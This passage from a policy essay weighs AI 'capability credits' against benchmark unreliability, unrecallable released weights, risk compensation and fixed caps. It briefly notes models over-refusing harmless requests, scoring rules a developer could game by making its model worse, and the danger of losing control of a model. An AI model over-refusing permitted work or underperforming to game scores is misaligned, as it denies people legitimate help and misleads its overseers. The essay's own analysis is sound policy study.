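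Later studies suggest that the problem persists. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Benchmarks that claimed to measure the same safety property often ranked the models differently. Scores for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more strongly related to capability than to one another, though the relation to capability was negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour. The findings held both for models released before October 2024 and for those released after.

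Scores on one widely reported bias test illustrate the difficulty, because they followed reasoning ability more closely than other measures of bias. The test asks which of two people is strong when the text says only that a man and a woman often go to the gym together. The correct answer is that nobody can tell, so a model that picks the man may be biased or may just reason poorly. Models that refused harmful requests more often also tended to refuse harmless ones more often, so a credit for refusals alone would reward a developer for making its model less useful.

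Desai and colleagues caution that weak agreement between benchmarks doesn't prove any of them is badly made, since "safety" may cover several unrelated properties. But a credit market needs a single unit of safety, and these results are a reason to doubt that one exists.

The scoring formula also matters. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examines a benchmark in which models judge whether records of an AI agent's actions are safe or unsafe. The main score combines how many unsafe records a model catches with how often its warnings are right. A model that called every record unsafe would score 0.690, higher than five of the 21 real models, all of which could tell the two apart to some extent. If credits were based on this score, a developer could earn them by making its model worse at the task.

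Some evidence suggests that safety can improve separately from general capability. Wang and colleagues found that models that refused harmful tasks when acting as agents also tended to resist attempts to bypass their safeguards, even after an adjustment for general knowledge. The correlation was 0.72 across 19 models, though the margin of error was wide. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of how AI agents fail, reports that safety-specific training reduced vulnerability substantially more than greater capability alone would predict. A regulator could therefore identify some genuine improvements if it chose narrow tests. Developers would still have an incentive to offer the cheapest improvements and to lobby for tests on which their next model would do well anyway.

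### A released model can't be recalled

If a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the finished system), anyone can copy them, and no regulator can get every copy back. Keeping the weights private delays the spread of the model's abilities but doesn't prevent it. Rivals can steal the weights or train their own models on the model's answers, which is one reason the AI Futures Project expects limits on American companies to slow Chinese companies too. Open models have usually followed the best private ones by months.

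Safety research may take much longer to produce usable results than an open model takes to match a new release. Suppose a developer releases a model in January and offsets it by funding a three-year research project. If an open model of the same ability appears in October, anyone can misuse it for more than two years before the project produces results, and if the project fails, nobody can undo the January release.

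A time multiplier would make the developer fund more research but, as with wetlands, it wouldn't prevent harm in the meantime. The extra research can't help people who lose their savings to fraud before it is done, and it is useless if the model contributes to a disaster in its first year.

The regulator could remove the delay by issuing credits only for finished research. A developer that wanted to train a model this year would then have to buy credits for work already completed. But much of that research would have happened without a credit market, so this rule could make the additionality problem worse. Like old pollution credits, finished research also loses value over time, because a defence that worked against last year's attacks may not work against this year's.

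### One large run or ten small ones

Even a credit that offsets compute perfectly can let total risk rise if it allows developers to combine many small runs into a large one. Suppose the risk from a training run grows with the square of its size. Ten runs of size 1 then carry 10 units of risk in total, while one run of size 10 uses the same compute but carries 100.

Suppose a developer plans a run of size 5 and wants to double it. It buys credits from five other developers, each of which cancels a run of size 1. Total compute stays at 10, but risk rises from 30 units (25 for the larger run and 5 for the small ones) to 100. The expansion adds 75 units of risk, so offsetting it would take 75 cancelled small runs, or 15 for each unit of added compute. Going from size 10 to size 15 would take 125 cancellations, or 25 for each added unit, so no single ratio can be right for every trade.

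The square is an assumption, because nobody has measured how risk grows with compute. Combining developers' runs might even reduce risk if the main danger is that a careless team loses control of a model or lets somebody steal it, since ten teams have more chances to make that mistake than one. But a one-for-one credit is safe only if risk rises no faster than compute. That condition fails for very large runs, where it matters most, if they can produce abilities that smaller ones can't.

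### More safety can lead to more danger

The examples so far have assumed that credited safety work makes AI safer. *Notes on risk compensation* (Trammell, 2024) explains how even genuine safety work can fail to reduce the chance of a catastrophe, because a system's owners may take more risks with it once it is safer. Drivers may speed up when their cars protect them better, and a company may release a more capable model because new training methods have made its models more reliable.

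Trammell's model has a single developer that chooses a level of capability, C, measured by the benefit it brings if all goes well. S is the amount of safety work that other people have already done. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe is

e^(−C/S)

This chance falls as capability rises and increases with safety work. The constant k is how much better the developer considers life without the new AI than a catastrophe, which counts as zero. The developer therefore maximises

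(C + k) × e^(−C/S)

The developer's best choice is to set capability at C = S − k, or to build no AI if safety work S is less than k. If the developer does build, the chance of survival is e^(−(1 − k/S)), which falls as S rises. With little safety work, the developer considers the technology too dangerous to build. More safety work makes the risk worth taking, and the developer then raises capability so far that the danger ends up higher than before.

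The table applies the model with k = 1. In the middle column, the developer can choose any level of capability. In the last column, technology or profit limits useful capability to 3.

| Safety work, S | Chance of survival if a rule holds C at 1 | If the developer chooses C | If it chooses C up to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 61% | 61% | 61% |
| 4 | 78% | 47% | 47% |
| 10 | 90% | 41% | 74% |
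| 30 | 97% | 38% | 90% |

The result holds only if the developer prefers life without the new AI to a catastrophe and is holding back a lot because of the danger. Once the developer has reached the highest capability it would want anyway, further safety work can only help, as in the last two rows of the right-hand column. Aircraft followed this pattern. Early improvements led to more flying and more crashes, because nobody would fly often if planes still crashed as frequently as the first prototypes. Later improvements made each flight much safer, because passengers gain little from a more reckless pilot.

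Trammell doesn't claim to know how strong the effect is for AI, but guesses in *Notes on risk compensation* that safety concerns weren't restraining companies much in 2024, so they had little caution to relax. This could change if a future system had enormous potential benefits and an obvious risk of disaster.

An offset credit would build risk compensation into the law. Each unit of safety work would give a developer the right to add capability, even if the developer would otherwise have used the gain to reduce risk. False credits could make this worse by making developers overconfident. If a developer believes S is 8 when it is actually 4, the developer chooses a capability of 7 instead of 3, and the chance of survival falls from 47% to 17%. Trammell suggests combining safety work with a cap on capability. With the cap, every increase in safety raises the chance of survival, as the table's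 second column shows.

### Fraud, catastrophe and the case for a fixed limit

Some harms from AI add up much as pollution does. If a new model leads to $10 million of extra fraud a year, and the developer pays for defences that prevent $10 million of fraud elsewhere, total losses stay level, although the victims are different people. Banks and the police can count many of these losses. If total losses rise, the regulator can raise the offset ratio the next year.

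A false credit is harder to detect when the harm is a catastrophe, because the harm is only a probability until it happens. Suppose a new model adds a 1% annual chance of disaster and a credit is supposed to remove the same chance from another source. Even if the credit were false, that source would cause no disaster in 99 years out of 100, so the regulator couldn't learn from experience that the credit was false. Auditors or researchers found serious errors in the schemes for factories, forests and waste gas years later, but the first clear evidence of an error in a catastrophe credit may be the disaster itself.

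In 1974, the economist Martin Weitzman asked when a regulator should cap a harmful activity and when it should tax it. If the regulator knew every cost and benefit, a cap and a tax could produce the same result. In practice, it doesn't know how much firms will pay to continue. A cap keeps the quantity certain and lets the cost vary, while a tax does the reverse. Weitzman showed that the better choice depends on whether the harm from an extra unit rises faster than the benefit of an extra unit falls.

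Suppose a regulator wants developers to use 100 units of compute and expects a tax of $10 million per unit to achieve this. Demand turns out to be stronger than expected, and the 100th unit is worth $15 million to developers. Each further unit is worth $0.25 million less than the one before, so developers use 120 units under the tax. The extra 20 units are worth $250 million to them in total.

| Harm from each extra unit | Total harm from the extra 20 units | Better rule |
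|---|---|---|
| Always $10 million | $200 million | Tax, by $50 million |
| Starts at $10 million and rises by $1 million a unit | $400 million | Cap, by $150 million |

In general, where *s* is the typical error in the regulator's estimate of what a unit is worth, *c* is how fast that value falls per unit and *b* is how fast the harm from each unit rises, the expected advantage of a tax is

s² × (c − b) / (2c²)

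When b is larger than c, it is negative and the cap is better. Routine fraud is closer to the table's first row, since one more scam does about as much damage as the last. A danger threshold is closer to the second row, because a small increase in capability could do far more harm than all the growth before it.

If developers can buy unlimited credits for $10 million a unit, they will expand until another unit is worth less than that to them, just as they would under the tax. A cap with unlimited offsets therefore only puts a price on expansion, and that price depends on how cheaply sellers can produce credits rather than on the harm.

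A government could at least tie a fee to the harm. In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) proposes compulsory government insurance for AI developers, with fees that reflect the risk each one creates. The government would estimate the risk by surveying experts, including the developers, under a scoring system that rewards honest answers. Trout recommends using the fees to help fund safety research. A developer could still take the risk by paying the fee, so when the danger rises steeply, Weitzman's argument for a fixed limit applies here too.

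But that argument is weaker if nobody knows where the danger starts. If the threshold could lie anywhere between 100 and 1,000 units, each extra unit adds only a small chance of crossing it, so expected harm rises gradually and a price looks better again. Part of the case for a strict limit is that some harm can't be undone. The regulator can raise the price after a year of too much fraud, but after a catastrophe it may be too late.

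### A stricter kind of credit

Supporters of capability credits could answer many of these objections by tightening the rules. They could set a high offset ratio, issue credits only for completed work and ban the use of credits above a danger threshold. For example, if 20% of credits are additional, 20% of the reduction leaks away and each remaining unit is worth half a unit at the new source, the break-even ratio is 12.5 to 1. Ecologists have suggested similar ratios for habitat. Such rules might work for small models that mainly cause harms such as fraud and spam, if the regulator can measure those harms and check the defences.

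A high ratio doesn't help if a credit represents no reduction or protects against the wrong danger. The threshold would also have to fall as algorithms improved, for the same reasons a compute cap would. Above the threshold, where the most capable models are, the scheme would become an ordinary fixed limit. The strict version is defensible largely because it doesn't let credits offset the risks that people most want to control.

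The alternative is to require safety work without giving anything in return. *AI Systems of Concern* (2023) argues for pursuing several strategies at once, using an analogy with power generation. The world can capture carbon, switch to cleaner energy and use less power, and because each strategy is uncertain, it should ideally pursue all three. For AI, the corresponding strategies include research on keeping systems under control and caps on how advanced they may become. An offset would treat these as substitutes, letting a developer do less of one if it did more of another.

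In August 2026, the AI Futures Project suggested requiring American companies to use at least 25% of their compute for safety work and at least 70% to run models for outside customers. That would leave at most 5% for everything else, including training more capable models. Safety work would not entitle a company to exceed this limit.

The proposal also addresses the labelling problem by having auditors check that the company had published all the code and results from that 25%, with limited exceptions, instead of deciding whether each project counts as safety research. A company has little reason to disguise capability research as safety work if its rivals can read the results, and outsiders could spot the worst abuses. But this rule mainly removes the private advantage, since published work might still make everybody's models more capable.

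Like the cap on capabilities research in the previous section, these percentages don't limit total compute. The AI Futures Project therefore wants the government to measure how capable the leading models are and adjust the minimums. It also describes a temporary pause on capability improvements as a simpler first step. One way to enforce it would be to require companies to use all their compute for outside customers.

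Companies' record on voluntary safety promises is a reason to make such minimums compulsory. OpenAI once promised to devote to safety 20% of the computing power it had secured. According to Arbel, it later left its safety team with only 1 to 2%. OpenAI has said that the promise covered safety work across the whole company, so whether it kept the promise depends on which work is counted. *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, 2026) describes a report by the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, which found that the largest companies had weakened key commitments. Anthropic ranked highest, with a C+.

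The AI Futures Project's ideal is for regulation to limit risk itself, using independent assessors. Its example is a rule that each company must create less than a 1% risk of an existential catastrophe per month. This would reward companies for choosing safer algorithms, even ones that were ten times less efficient, and would let companies advance when they had strong evidence of safety. The group concedes that such assessments are subjective and therefore vulnerable to an incompetent or malicious government.

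A limit for each company also lets total risk grow with the number of companies. One company that stayed at 1% a month would create a risk of about 11% over a year. With five such companies, the total would be about 45% if their risks were independent. To keep total risk from growing, the regulator would have to set one limit for all companies together, and a new company could enter only if the others reduced their share.
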